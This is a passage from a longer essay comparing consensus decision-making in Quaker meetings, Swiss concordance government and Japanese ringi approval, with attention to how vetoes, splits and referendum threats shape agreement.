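The 1776 rule produced unity partly by removing people who disagreed. Disagreement also split Philadelphia Yearly Meeting in two in 1827, and several other yearly meetings, including Indiana's, followed in 1828. The Orthodox party stressed the Bible and Christian doctrine, while the followers of the preacher Elias Hicks gave priority to the Spirit's guidance within each person. More silent waiting was unlikely to settle the dispute, because the Quaker business method assumes that members already agree on how people come to know God's will. Both Philadelphia bodies called themselves Philadelphia Yearly Meeting until they reunited in 1955.

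Slavery divided Friends again in 1843. By then Quakers in Indiana agreed that owning people was a sin but disagreed about whether to join public campaigns and help slaves escape. Supporters of the activist Levi Coffin left and formed their own yearly meeting. Quaker Theology's *The Separation Generation* lists further departures in 1904, 1926, 1937 and 1957, several of them by evangelical groups.

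The latest series began in Indiana, where a congregation had declared that it welcomed gay and lesbian people. The argument soon widened to whether a yearly meeting could overrule a congregation at all. According to Friends Journal's *Timeline of Indiana Yearly Meeting Schism*, a task force proposed in February 2012 to create two yearly meetings, one whose congregations would be accountable to each other and one whose congregations would be subordinate to the yearly meeting. Each congregation was to choose by 1 September. Quaker Theology's *Separation Accomplished* reports that 45 congregations stayed and 15 ended up in a New Association of Friends. Many on both sides seemed relieved, but *I saw also that there was an ocean*, written by a dismayed member, says that a schism meant Friends had not worked hard enough at reconciliation.

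In the Northwest, the yearly meeting's statement of faith listed homosexual acts alongside incest and sexual violence, as The Crescent's *Quaker Church Splits Over Disputes on LGBT Issues* (2017) reported, and a growing number of members objected. On 24 July 2015 the elders expelled a congregation, West Hills Friends. Quaker Theology's *Schisms* notes that they announced this hours after the annual sessions ended, when members could no longer respond as a meeting. The Oregon Encyclopedia reports that, after a long search for common ground, several congregations formed Sierra-Cascades Yearly Meeting in 2017.

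North Carolina followed a similar course. In 2016 its leaders considered dividing the yearly meeting between Friends who stressed the authority of Scripture and the yearly meeting and those who stressed congregational autonomy. The yearly meeting broke up in 2017. The historian Stephen Angell explains in Friendly Letter's *New Split, Old Issue* that same-sex marriage also split Wilmington Yearly Meeting, in Ohio and Tennessee. Nobody seems to have reported a division on that scale in 2025 or 2026.

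Splits make the method's long record look better than it is. While Indiana's 60 or so congregations belonged together, any minute on the yearly meeting's authority would have met strong opposition. Once they had separated, each side could agree easily, and a later observer might count two successful consensus bodies instead of one that failed. In the toy model, a split lowers *d* without changing anyone's mind. Leaving serves as an unwritten fallback rule for when Friends can neither unite nor bear to wait.

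Still, Quakers have kept some members who disagree. Philadelphia's two halves reunited, and Sheeran later found Christ-centred Friends and others who did not regard Jesus as God deciding business in the same meetings. He thought their beliefs mattered less than whether they had felt a divine presence in worship. The Quaker disputes over sexuality may have been impossible to settle under any rule, since churches that vote, such as the United Methodists, have split over it too. Britain Yearly Meeting agreed to recognise same-sex marriages in 2009 without dividing, perhaps because its members were more alike on the question to begin with.

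British Friends have recently made another large change without a vote. Britain Yearly Meeting's *Minutes of Yearly Meeting 2026, May* (2026) record the end of Meeting for Sufferings, their national representative body, after 350 years. Friends had agreed to this in 2024 and had worked on the arrangements since. Harder questions may be coming, since the papers Britain Yearly Meeting (2025) circulated after a December meeting included one on gender diversity.

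At the same gathering in May, Friends spent parts of two days on how to handle conflict. In an agreed minute, they admitted that "too often, we sweep tensions and conflicts under the carpet" and said that people need to feel safe enough to voice disagreement. So some of the restraint in Quaker meetings comes from members wanting to avoid a quarrel.

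## Swiss concordance: shared government under the threat of a referendum

Quakers who disagree can appeal to a common faith, but the seven ministers of Switzerland's Federal Council come from parties that campaign against one another. Even so, the same four parties have governed together for nearly all the time since 1959. Their system of concordance combines three practices. The parties share out the seats in the Council. All members of the Council defend its decisions in public, a duty known as collegiality. And before a bill reaches parliament, officials look for a version that parties, cantons and interest groups can accept.

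Sharing government does not guarantee compromise. Linder and Mueller (2021), in *Consensus Democracy*, describe how three centre-right parties regularly overruled the smaller parties of the left on public finance, energy and the environment in the 1980s, even though the government was supposed to include everyone. Collegiality binds ministers but not their parties, so a party can campaign against a law that its own ministers have to defend.

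### Where a majority is enough

No law determines which parties get seats in the Council. The two chambers of parliament sit together and elect the ministers one at a time, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. In December 2019, the seven ministers won between 145 and 218 of a possible 246 votes. No party has close to half the members of parliament, so every minister needs support from rival parties.

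The Federal Council decides by majority. Under Article 19 of the *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997), at least four members must be present, a decision needs at least three votes, and the chair's vote counts double in a tie. So three ministers can legally decide for all seven, and Article 12 obliges the others to represent the decision too.

The Swiss Federal Council decides by consensus whenever possible and sometimes holds a vote, according to its *Federal Council meeting*. It deals with some 2,500 items a year, or roughly 50 at each weekly meeting, which leaves little time to argue about most of them. Uncontested items go on an orange list and usually pass quickly. Politically important ones go on a white list, and ministers discuss them one by one, occasionally over several meetings.

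Much of the bargaining happens before the ministers meet. According to the government's own account, a department consults other offices about its draft, and the other ministers can then comment on it, so that disagreements come out early. The official reason is that a decision will last only if everyone who made it can support it, perhaps with reservations.

That may well be how ministers think, but outsiders can't check how often a minister gives way because four colleagues are against him. The Council meets in private, and collegiality bars a defeated minister from complaining in public. He even has to argue for the decision he opposed, whereas a Quaker who stands aside may have his dissent recorded in the minutes.

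A bill needs a majority in each chamber of parliament and fails if the chambers can't settle their differences over it. Parliament cannot bring down the government with a vote of no confidence, so its members can reject the government's proposals without that risk, and the four governing parties do not always vote together.

### The threat behind the compromise

Swiss voters can reject laws that parliament has passed. Under Article 141 of the Federal Constitution, a new federal law goes to a popular vote if 50,000 voters, fewer than 1% of the electorate, sign a request for one within 100 days of the law's publication. Eight cantons can also request a vote. The law fails if a majority of those voting reject it. Changes to the constitution go to a vote automatically.

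Opponents use this right against fewer than 7% of laws, according to Linder and Mueller. Since the right was introduced in 1874, voters have rejected roughly two in five of the challenged laws, or about 3% of all laws. The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in *Plebiszit und pluralitäre Demokratie* (1970) that the referendum matters most because of what politicians do to avoid one.

A party with too few seats to defeat a law in parliament can still collect signatures to force a referendum, and it may win the vote by persuading other parties' supporters. The majority can't be sure which of its laws would survive, and it may lose years of work on one that doesn't. It therefore benefits from finding out early what its opponents would accept and changing the bill to suit them. If the same opponents can threaten one law after another, the majority has a reason to offer them a place in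 government, where they share responsibility for the results. Opponents with no prospect of winning a majority also benefit, because they can shape laws instead of only defeating a few.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to the majority, opponents are certain to force a vote, and voters reject 40% of such laws. Passing the law without compromise is worth 60 on average, so the majority gains from any compromise worth more than 60 to it that opponents won't challenge. If opponents challenge a law with probability *p* and voters reject a challenged law with probability *q*, the majority should be willing to give up to a share *pq* of the law's value to protect it from a challenge. For an ordinary law, *q* is probably well below 40%, because opponents mostly challenge laws they think they can defeat.

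A party that joins the government under this bargain keeps its right to call a referendum. Gut (2026), in *Bundesratswahl und „Zauberformel“*, complains that the governing parties are completely free to fight the government's policies, and do so. He thinks this has made the parties at both ends of the political spectrum more radical, because their moderates can't argue that the party must behave responsibly to stay in office.

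Linder and Mueller are more hopeful, because the parties deal with each other repeatedly. A party that breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate, and opponents on one issue may need each other on the next. Their argument depends on alliances changing from issue to issue. In the 1980s the same centre-right parties kept winning, so these repeated dealings gave the left little protection.

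### Consultation before a bill

When the Federal Council wants a new law, it often appoints a committee of experts, most of whom also represent some interest. Linder and Mueller explain that members use the committee to announce the conditions under which they would support or fight the reform. Employers and unions, for example, may adjust a social security plan to suit each other. The responsible department then drafts a bill and sends it to the cantons, the parties, the main economic associations and other affected groups, though anyone may reply. Officials try to keep only the parts with enough support and to leave no participant worse off than before.

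A group that replies to a consultation has no veto, since the authorities can ignore its views. Its reply carries weight because the group might win a referendum, and some groups have a much better chance of winning than others. Linder and Mueller think consumer organisations pose little threat, because their members often disagree and are hard to mobilise. Big companies can easily organise against a new regulation, and can also threaten to leave the country.

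People who take no part are worse off still. Employees who agree to work more in return for an extra week of holiday bear the burden of the compromise themselves, but if the deal funds the holiday by cutting future employees' benefits, the burden falls on people who had no say. Consultation reduces this risk only for organised groups.

Compromise is also easier over money than over things that cannot be divided. In 1977 the Federal Council proposed daylight saving time. Farmers objected that their cows would give less milk, and moving the clocks by half an hour would have helped nobody. The farmers called a referendum and won. Being an hour out of step with the neighbouring countries proved impractical, so two years later parliament passed a new law and the farmers gave in. Experience settled that dispute but not the one over abortion, which remained deadlocked for more than 20 years. Both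 sides forced popular votes, but neither could win a majority for its position.

A law can be defeated in a referendum even when the large organisations broadly agree on it. In 1969 students at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology called a referendum on a new law about their university and defeated the law. Linder and Mueller compare a fragile compromise to a ship loaded with loosely tied barrels. When one small group abandons the compromise, larger ones follow and it fails, as the ship capsizes when its barrels break loose.

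### From one party to four

Modern Switzerland began in 1848 with one party, the Radicals, holding every seat in the Federal Council. The table shows how they gave up most of those seats.

| Start of year | Radicals (now FDP) | Catholic Conservatives (now the Centre) | Farmers' party (now SVP) | Social Democrats (SP) | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1849 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1892 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
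| 1920 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1930 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1944 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1960 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2004 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2009 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2016 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After 1874 the Catholic Conservatives used the new referendum to bring down one important Radical project after another. In 1891 the Radicals offered them a seat in government, which the Catholic Conservatives accepted. Parliament elected Jean-Marie Musy to the second Catholic seat in December 1919 and Rudolf Minger to the farmers' first in December 1929, although Linder and Mueller date these seats to 1908 and 1928. The 1919 date matters because the first election under proportional representation had cost the Radicals their parliamentary majority only weeks earlier, so they needed partners in parliament as well as protection from referendums.

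The Social Democrats waited longer to enter government. By 1935 they were the largest party in the National Council, the lower chamber, with 27% of the seats, but the other parties refused to govern with them. They received a seat in the government in 1943 and gave it up in 1953 after voters rejected their minister's plan for the federal finances. In 1959 they returned with two seats. The resulting division, two seats each for the three largest parties and one for the fourth, became known as the magic formula.

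By 2003 the farmers' party had become the Swiss People's Party (SVP), which stood well to the right and was now the largest in the National Council. Parliament gave it a second seat, taken from the Christian Democrats, and elected Christoph Blocher, the party's most prominent politician, to fill it. Four years later parliament refused to re-elect him and chose another SVP member, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf. Her party expelled her for accepting, and she then represented a new party, the BDP, until she left office in 2015. Parliament replaced her with Guy Parmelin of the SVP, restoring the formula.

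### Calculation or loyalty

Linder and Mueller think the referendum explains most of this history. They argue that the Radicals agreed to the 1891 arrangement under pressure, because their large majority in parliament was becoming useless, though they accept that it looked like friendly agreement. The timing supports their argument. A league of Catholic cantons lost a short civil war in 1847, and the wish for internal peace should have been strongest in the decades that followed. But the Radicals governed alone in those decades, and shared power only after the Catholics had found a way to defeat their laws.

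The rival explanation is that Swiss politicians compromise out of loyalty to the country and a wish to keep it at peace. Linder and Mueller cite some evidence that attitudes differ, a study in which German business leaders sought compromise less than Swiss ones did and relied more on their rank. The case of the Social Democrats is better evidence. With more than a quarter of the seats, the party could surely have threatened many laws, but the other parties kept it out of government until the war made national unity urgent. In 1937 employers and unions in the engineering industry had already agreed to settle their disputes without strikes or lockouts. The government had urged them to agree, but the deal was not a law and so could not be challenged in a referendum.

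The majority seems to have begun sharing power out of calculation, and loyalty helps to explain when it extended the arrangement to a class enemy. Each motive may also strengthen the other. Politicians who must bargain with the same people for decades may come to trust them, and Linder and Mueller cite research finding that politicians who share power listen to their opponents with more respect. That trust and respect might outlast the threat that produced them, but nobody can test this while the Swiss still have the referendum.

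### Less agreement than before

Until the mid-1970s, economic growth gave the parties more to distribute, which made compromise easier. After that, one group's gain in social security or health care was more often another's loss, and the parties began to disagree about the environment and later about Europe.

Bochsler, Hänggli and Häusermann (2015), in *Consensus Lost*, compared party polarisation across Europe using a 2014 survey in which experts placed each party on economic and cultural scales. They measured polarisation as the standard deviation of the parties' positions, weighted by vote share. Switzerland was among the most polarised countries on both scales. Unusually, its strongest parties also stood furthest apart, with the SVP at one end and the Social Democrats and Greens at the other. Earlier research that Bochsler and colleagues cite shows polarisation rising over the previous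 thirty years.

These figures describe what parties stand for, and parties that are far apart can still strike deals. But other studies that Bochsler and colleagues review suggest that behaviour has changed too. Alliances in parliament now vary more and include fewer parties. Governing parties also make more use of the popular initiative, which lets citizens propose a constitutional change and force a vote on it. Before 1990 they never launched more than three initiatives in a decade, but they launched nine in the decade after 2000. Bochsler and colleagues connect this to competition for votes. They conclude that Switzerland still has the institutions of power-sharing but practises it much less than in the 1980s.

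Early consultation also settles less than it used to. Linder and Mueller report that parliament, which once had a reputation for accepting whatever the interest groups had agreed, now changes the government's bills much more often. International agreements may be part of the reason. Sciarini, Fischer and Traber (2015) repeated a study of the most important Swiss decisions of the 1970s. Only one of the 13 decisions in the original study had a strong international side, compared with more than a third thirty years later. Domestic groups have less room to bargain over terms that other governments have already accepted.

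More recent evidence is patchier. Rigendinger (2026), in *Switzerland's biggest issues get bogged down in parliament*, reported that members of parliament were struggling with pensions, nuclear power and a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. One difficult session doesn't prove a trend, and pensions caused conflict long before 2026. The low share of challenged laws is some reason to doubt that the system has broken down, but a single percentage can't show whether challenges are becoming more common.

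### The fight over a seat in 2026

The Council still follows the adjusted formula. The official list of its members for 2026 shows two ministers each from the SVP, the Social Democrats and the FDP, and one from the Centre. On 2 October, Parmelin, the president for 2026, announced that he would leave the government at the end of the year (Euronews, *Switzerland's president says he will quit government at end of year*, 2026). Parliament is due to elect his successor on 9 December.

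By custom, a party proposes candidates for its own seat and parliament chooses among them. On 20 November, after 13 rounds of voting, the SVP's members of parliament nominated Thomas Aeschi, their leader, and Michael Graber. Gut objects that these nominations would force parliament to choose a male hardliner from German-speaking Switzerland and would halve the representation of French speakers. Five youth parties, including the Centre's, also opposed both candidates, according to Bulleri (2026) in *Gemeinsamer Appell*.

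Parliament can legally elect someone other than the SVP's nominee, as it did in 2007. The SVP has since made that much harder by adopting a rule that expels any member who accepts a seat without the party's nomination. Parliament would have to find an SVP politician willing to leave the party, and electing one would upset the formula, at least for a time. Gut regards the rule as a severe restriction on parliament's right to choose.

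Blocher, whose removal led to the rule, has called the choice of candidates an accident and accused his party of putting concordance at risk. Cavalli (2026), in *Intrigen, Familienkrach, Reue*, reports that Blocher recommends Pierre Alain Schnegg, a French-speaking alternative whom the party could readmit afterwards. But Blunschi (2026), in *Viel Wut auf das SVP-Ticket*, expected the SVP's plan to succeed despite the anger.

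The dispute shows that a party can gain more control over its own seat than any minister has over the Council's decisions. Lucien Fluri (2026) argues in *Ces fausses traditions qui biaisent l'élection d'un conseiller fédéral* that the custom of choosing only from a party's list gives some parties too much power, since without it hardly any other party would vote for an SVP candidate. The custom holds because each governing party has its own seats to protect. If parliament ignores the SVP's list this year, the SVP can ignore another party's list next time.

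The formula is also open to dispute because it has no rule for two parties of almost equal strength. In the 2023 elections the Centre finished about 0.2 percentage points behind the FDP, which has twice as many ministers. Swissinfo's *Swiss Centre Party eyes another seat in government as 2027 elections loom* (2026) reports that the Centre now wants a second seat.

### Does anyone hold a veto?

No single minister can block a decision of the Federal Council, and a party can block a bill in parliament only with a majority in one of the chambers. With 50,000 signatures, opponents of a law can force a referendum, but this only delays the law until voters decide whether to keep it. Concordance has lasted for generations and covers important decisions, and objections do stop some of them. But because an objector always needs a majority somewhere, concordance is not a counterexample to the prediction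 that a group will stall if every member can block.

The 1930s suggest that the prediction applies to Switzerland too. Opponents came closest to holding vetoes during the Depression, when even fairly small groups found they could win referendums and challenges from all sides blocked legislation. Parliament bypassed them by declaring laws urgent, which exempted the laws from a popular vote. During the Second World War the Federal Council used special powers to issue some 1,800 emergency ordinances, while parliament passed about 220 laws and ordinances. In 1949 voters restricted the urgency procedure, which since then has been able to postpone a popular vote by a year at most.

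Concordance is better evidence for the weaker claim that a majority able to act alone will often make concessions to win wider agreement if the losers can appeal to the voters. Buchanan and Tullock thought that a country as divided as Switzerland would need too much effort to reach near-unanimity. The Swiss case does not disprove this, because Swiss rules do not require near-unanimity.

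## Ringi: approval by circulated document

In a Japanese company or ministry, a colleague's proposal may need a section chief's seal before it can go ahead. If the section chief loses an argument, he can't appeal to the voters as a Swiss governing party can. Pudelko's *Decision making in Japanese companies* reports that in large firms of the 1980s and early 1990s, one document might need the seals of as many as 80 people.

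If each of them had even a 3% chance of stopping a proposal, only about 9% of proposals would pass in the toy model. Yet Pudelko reports that these decisions are virtually always unanimous. Either people raise their objections before the document circulates, or a seal is a much weaker veto than it looks.

### One proposal's route

Suppose the purchasing section of a car maker wants to change the supplier of a part. In Pudelko's account, perhaps three younger employees are sent to ask every manager the change would affect for his opinion. This is nemawashi, a gardener's word for digging around a tree and trimming its roots before moving it. The managers can raise ideas and worries fairly freely, because talking doesn't yet commit them to anything. The employees then write a proposal and circulate it. If someone rejects it, the employees write another and start again.

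Much of the persuasion happens over drinks, dinner or golf. When a manager resists, the employees may bring in a go-between, such as a friend of his or a graduate of the same university, and favours owed can matter more than the supplier's merits. Machizawa (2013), in *Nemawashi*, adds that the organiser first finds out whether most people agree and then tries to persuade the doubters, often by appealing to their loyalty to the group.

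The employees draft the formal document, the ringisho, only after everyone has agreed. It passes from the lowest-ranking manager to the highest, and each one stamps the cover sheet with his official seal. The proposal becomes a decision when the president adds the final seal.

Ministries work in much the same way. Tanaka (1976), in *りん議制の再検討*, explains that a simple matter goes straight up one chain of command, while a complicated one also goes to offices in other chains. Officials along the way check the draft and may correct it, or leave it in their desks if they dislike it.

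Pudelko says that formal meetings in Japanese firms usually confirm what people have already settled in private, and that any agreement a manager gave in those talks is a firm commitment. If he changed his mind at the meeting because of a new argument, his colleagues would see it as a betrayal of trust. Objections therefore usually have to come before the meeting, whereas members of the committees Urfalino describes can still object when the chair sums up.

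### What a seal means

Ringi formally requires unanimity, since everyone on the route must actively approve, but a seal need not express full agreement. According to Pudelko, a person who stamps the document acknowledges that the others have properly heard his opinion and promises to support the decision even if he would have preferred another. A Quaker who accepts a minute with private reservations does something similar.

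Ezra Vogel, a Harvard sociologist whose views Tanaka summarises, thought that a section usually puts its seal on another section's document because the matter is unimportant or does not intrude on its territory. On this view, ringi protects each section's right to be consulted about its own business, and a seal is much like a member's silence in a committee where proposals pass unless someone objects. Vogel added that a section that stamps a document without studying it still shares the responsibility.

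Some officials stamped the documents without reading them. Kiyoaki Tsuji, a scholar of Japanese bureaucracy, complained of these "blind seals" from senior officials who had too many papers to get through each day.

### From below or from above

A 1965 essay by Tsuji became the leading account of ringi as decision-making from below. Ito sets out its argument in *行政改革と稟議制の変容*, a history of attempts to reform the practice. A junior official with no power to decide writes the draft. The offices concerned examine it one by one instead of meeting to discuss it, and only the head of the ministry can give final approval. Tsuji thought that this wasted time, spread responsibility too thinly and weakened leadership. It also gave junior officials a veto of sorts, since anyone who disliked a document could hold on to it.

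*Ringisei* (1973), a study of the civil service before 1945, links the idea that decisions came from below to an often repeated belief that superiors approved or stalled ringi documents but never rejected them. If so, whoever wrote the draft would in effect decide. But superiors would also have had nothing to reject if juniors drafted only what their superiors had already accepted.

Seiichi Inoue, a former agriculture ministry official, argued in 1981 that ministries work in roughly this second way. In Ito's summary, Inoue says officials settle the content in careful talks before anyone writes the document, so it then moves quickly and nobody has a reason to delay it. Inoue also thought Tsuji had considered only papers that pass from desk to desk. Officials carry some documents round by hand and settle other matters without a ringisho.

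According to Tanaka, the Harvard historian Albert Craig similarly thought that in important cases the document served to inform everyone concerned of a decision officials had already made. He compared it to "referral and clearance" in American government, in which an office checks before acting that no other office objects. Vogel added that capable leaders supervise the drafting closely. Even where they don't, the drafter knows what his superiors want.

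Companies show evidence of direction from above too. Pudelko notes that senior managers often hint at the answer they want, so the long group process frequently confirms a choice made well before. Nguyen (2018), in *Transferability of Consensus Decision-Making Practice from a Japanese Multinational Corporation*, studied a company whose subsidiary in Hanoi used nemawashi and ringi almost exactly as the head office did. Nguyen attributes this to the head office wanting to control the subsidiary and sending managers from Japan to do so. A procedure that really left decisions to junior staff would be an odd choice for that purpose, although this evidence comes from only one company.

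Tsuji and Inoue may both have been right about their own time. *稟議制論と文書管理* (2013), by Jun Kitamura, examines the difference between their accounts, and Ito takes up Kitamura's suggestion that ringi changed in the 16 years between them. In the early post-war ministries, few written rules governed how a document should circulate. The ministries relied heavily on veteran junior officials, known as "living dictionaries", who knew the precedents from memory. A reformer complained in 1950 that even section chiefs had to flatter these officials to get anything done. By the late 1960s, most ministries had adopted the kinds of rules Inoue later described.

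Ito relies largely on rulebooks and reformers' complaints, which are better evidence of what ministries wanted than of what officials did. Still, the only official who knows the precedents can plausibly block a document whatever his rank, and he loses that power once a manual records them.

Pudelko also surveyed the heads of personnel at the top 500 companies in Japan, the United States and Germany. The Japanese respondents rated decision-making in their country's companies as slightly more top-down than bottom-up, though less top-down than the Americans and Germans rated theirs. They also described it as considerably more consensual. Consensual decision-making therefore need not be bottom-up, since a company can insist on everyone's agreement to a plan that came from the top. Heads of personnel may overestimate how much the top decides, but that would not as easily explain the differences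 between countries.

### Delay and blame

Reaching agreement takes a lot of time. Pudelko cites an estimate that a Japanese manager spends about 40% of his working day in meetings. Defenders usually say that execution is fast, because everyone who has to carry out the decision already knows about it and has promised to help. If so, Buchanan and Tullock's decision cost is incomplete, because it stops when the group decides and omits the time that agreement saves during execution.

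The evidence for fast execution is mostly anecdotal. Western managers complain that their Japanese partners take too long to decide, and Japanese managers complain that Western companies take too long to act. Pudelko concludes that either delay can matter more, depending on the case.

Around 1960, government inspectors examined the handling of a type of farmland permit that needed the agriculture minister's approval. Ito reports that a draft went through 13 or 14 stages and collected 15 to 19 seals just to get past the bureau chief. Processing took 40 days on average, or roughly three days a stage. Tsuji would have blamed officials for holding on to the papers, while Craig thought most of the delay in Japanese decisions came from the talks needed to reach agreement. The 40-day average cannot show which of them was right.

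The many seals on a document make it hard to say who is to blame if the decision turns out badly. Pudelko warns that everyone may assume someone else is responsible, so that nobody is. But Pudelko also finds that senior managers formally accept the blame for their subordinates' mistakes and may resign over them. Craig likewise cited the view that primary responsibility lies with the section chief, regardless of who wrote the draft.

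The two observations are compatible if a senior manager takes the blame because of his position, while nobody can tell whose judgment was at fault. A manager lower down then risks little by sealing a bad proposal, but he may lose his colleagues' goodwill by holding it up. In the toy model, this lowers *b*, the chance that someone who disagrees will block.

### Attempts to shorten the route

Ringi has outlasted many attempts to reform it. Most scholars trace it to the decades after 1868, when Japan built a modern state, but Konishi (2013), in *日本におけるセクショナリズムと稟議制の源流*, finds it in government offices of the preceding Edo period.

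In 1959 an advisory council recommended that documents go through only about three stages of approval, and the cabinet agreed to limit the number. The Administrative Management Agency, which led the reforms, thought better rules for handling documents mattered more than the number of seals. The rules that ministries later adopted allowed a deputy to seal a document for an absent superior and several offices to examine copies at the same time.

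In 1963, a government commission's panel made a more radical proposal to replace ringi with a document that named one official as the decision-maker. He would consult whomever he thought necessary and bear the responsibility himself. Other offices would no longer put their seals on the document, so they would lose any claim to a veto. Later reforms left the idea out.

Delegation worked better. Ministries let local offices or section chiefs give final approval for routine matters, and Ito collects several cases in which the ministries recorded the time saved.

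| Year | What needed approval | Who could now approve it | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Bus and truck licences | Directors of local transport bureaus | From 276 days to under 100 |
| 1964 | Use of the Japanese Industrial Standards mark | Directors of regional trade bureaus | From about 280 days to about 120 |
| 1964 | Disposal of spoiled or unneeded narcotics | Heads of regional narcotics offices | From three months to one |
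| 1965 | Certain documents in the Atomic Energy Bureau | Section chiefs | From 12 days to five |

These figures come from the government itself and include only changes with a reported benefit. They don't settle the argument between Tsuji and Craig, because delegation reduces both the number of people who have to talk to each other and the number of desks a document visits. They do suggest that the surest way to speed up a consensus procedure is to send fewer decisions through it.

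Companies have also tried limiting the number of seals. According to a management blog post by Belludi (2022), *Lessons from the Japanese Decision-Making Process*, Toyota has kept approvals to three seals since the early 1990s. Electronic approval can also save time by sending documents instantly and letting several people read them at once. But if Craig was right, circulating the document was never the main cause of delay.

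Officials seem to have been less hostile to ringi than the reformers were. In July 1976, Tanaka asked 118 local government officials on a training course what should happen to it. None wanted to abolish it, 109 wanted to keep it with improvements, and nine wanted to keep it as it was. However, Tanaka had just given them seven lectures on motivation and participation at work, and the questionnaire was partly a test of what they had learned. More tellingly, 98 still said after the lectures that circulating papers was not enough to keep people properly informed.

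### The party council that stopped being unanimous

The public rarely sees a veto in ringi, because objections usually come out in private talks. Vetoes are easier to study in Japanese politics. By custom, the cabinet decides unanimously, and so does the General Council of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. Both customs came under strain in 2005, when Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi tried to privatise the post office.

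The LDP examines government bills before they reach parliament. Oku (2014), in *事前審査制の起点と定着に関する一考察*, dates this practice to the party's founding in 1955 and thinks it was firmly established by the mid-1960s. The General Council makes the final decision in this review. Nishikawa (2016), in *自民党総務会の研究*, describes a body of 25 members whose meetings usually last about 15 minutes. They begin at eleven and cannot run past noon because all the members have lunch engagements. The council keeps no official minutes, so that members will speak freely. It also has no quorum, so a member who disagrees but doesn't want to block approval can stay away.

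The council already had a reputation for stopping reforms. In 1993 it insisted on an electoral reform that the opposition parties, which controlled the upper house, were certain to reject. Younger LDP members wanted a compromise, but Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa would not override the council. Susumu Yanase, one of the younger members, left the party and blamed the unanimity custom, complaining that even a majority was not enough to get a decision.

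His complaint does not fit the case very well. When the council discussed the matter on 11 June, only three members sided with the reformers, so a majority vote would almost certainly have produced the same result. Within days, some LDP members helped pass a no-confidence motion against their own government. After the election that followed, the party went into opposition for the first time.

In 2005 the LDP avoided a clear decision for as long as it could. According to the account by Japan Post, in April the party took the unusual step of letting the government submit six privatisation bills to parliament while the party was still debating them. This bypassed the opponents' veto without asking them to give it up. When the General Council finally had to approve the amended bills, it broke with custom by deciding by majority vote.

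The vote got the bills through the council but didn't persuade the losing side. On 5 July the lower house passed the bills by 233 votes to 228. A trade-union newsletter, JAM's *連合「郵政民営化法案の衆議院通過」で談話発表* (2005), reported that 37 LDP members voted against them and another 14 opponents stayed away or walked out. If three supporters had changed sides, the bills would have failed. The party's leaders had previously been able to judge from unanimity in the council whether they could count on their own members in parliament, but they could not judge this from a majority decision.

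### The minister who would not sign

The upper house rejected the bills in August, and Koizumi decided to dissolve the lower house and call an election, which required his cabinet's agreement.

Japan's constitution makes the cabinet collectively responsible to parliament, and an older school of lawyers concluded that cabinet decisions must therefore be unanimous. Saegusa (2023) notes in *イギリスにおける連帯責任の停止* that leading constitutional scholars now disagree, and think ministers must act as one towards the outside world, however they reach decisions among themselves. Government lawyers allow a form of standing aside. According to parliamentary answers collected in the Cabinet Secretariat's *「閣内不一致」（閣内不統一）に関する国会答弁について*, a minister may voice a different opinion as an individual politician as long as he follows the cabinet's policy as a minister.

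When Japan's cabinet meets, there is usually little left to disagree about. According to the official minutes (Prime Minister's Office, *閣議及び閣僚懇談会議事録*, 2025), Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba and 19 ministers met for 14 minutes on 21 October 2025 and approved all five items on the agenda. It was that cabinet's last day in office, so the agenda may have been lighter than usual. But such a short meeting can only confirm what officials and ministers have already settled, much as a ringisho does.

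In August 2005 the agriculture minister, Yoshinobu Shimamura, refused to sign the dissolution, and Koizumi dismissed him. Wikipedia's *Yoshinobu Shimamura* describes this as a forced resignation. Either way, the cabinet could then decide unanimously without him. His veto lasted only until the prime minister chose to remove him, so it was weaker than the objection of a Quaker at Gwynedd, who can at least expect the meeting to wait and look for another plan.

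Koizumi treated the party's rebels similarly. The LDP refused to endorse them at the election and ran candidates against some of them. It won a working majority, and parliament passed the privatisation bills that autumn. Only the objectors in the upper house had stopped the bills, for about two months. A prime minister can neither dismiss upper-house members nor force them into an early election.

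## Shared values and small stakes

Koizumi got a unanimous cabinet by removing the minister who disagreed. Most consensus bodies can't do that, and the usual explanations for why they last are that their members share values or that little is at stake. These explanations are separate, since siblings with the same outlook can fight for years over an inheritance, and strangers with little in common can easily agree on where to have lunch. In the toy model, shared values lower *d* (disagreement) and small stakes lower *b* (blocking by those who disagree).

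### What members might share

"Values" can mean goals, beliefs about the facts, or a view of how the group should decide. Suppose a housing cooperative is considering a new boiler. Members who all want lower bills may disagree about whether this boiler would cut them. Others may accept that it would but prefer to spend the money on a playground. Members who disagree about both may still agree that someone who is moving out next month shouldn't hold up the decision.

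A consensus body can most easily survive a disagreement over facts that can be checked, as the Swiss found with daylight saving time. If goals conflict, more discussion may only make the conflict clearer. In *The Origins of Collective Decision Making*, Blunden (2016) distinguishes two kinds of meeting that can look identical. In one, people assume they share the same interests and discuss how to pursue them. In the other, separate parties look for terms on which they can live together. He admits that the line is blurred for a family close to breaking up.

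Blunden also argues that consensus makes sense only if everyone can accept what happens when the group fails to agree. Eighteenth-century Quakers did not meet this condition on slavery, because members went on owning slaves when the group failed to agree.

### A town meeting and a crisis centre

Mansbridge, in *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), studied two small democracies through observation, documents and questionnaires. They were the town meeting of "Selby", in Vermont, and "Helpline", an urban crisis centre whose 41 employees believed in participatory democracy and decided by consensus.

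The members of each had largely common interests but far from equal influence. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Jane J. Mansbridge*, participation varied with class, gender, race and length of residence, much as it does in representative politics. Fear of conflict and pressure to agree also biased the decisions. Vermont town meetings decide by vote, so the pressure in Selby must have come from living among neighbours rather than from a rule requiring everyone's consent.

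Mansbridge distinguishes two forms of democracy. In unitary democracy, people with common interests meet face to face and talk until they agree. Adversary democracy is based on the assumption that interests conflict, and it gives each person an equal vote to protect their own. Writing for the Context Institute, she argues that both embody worthy ideals and suit different contexts.

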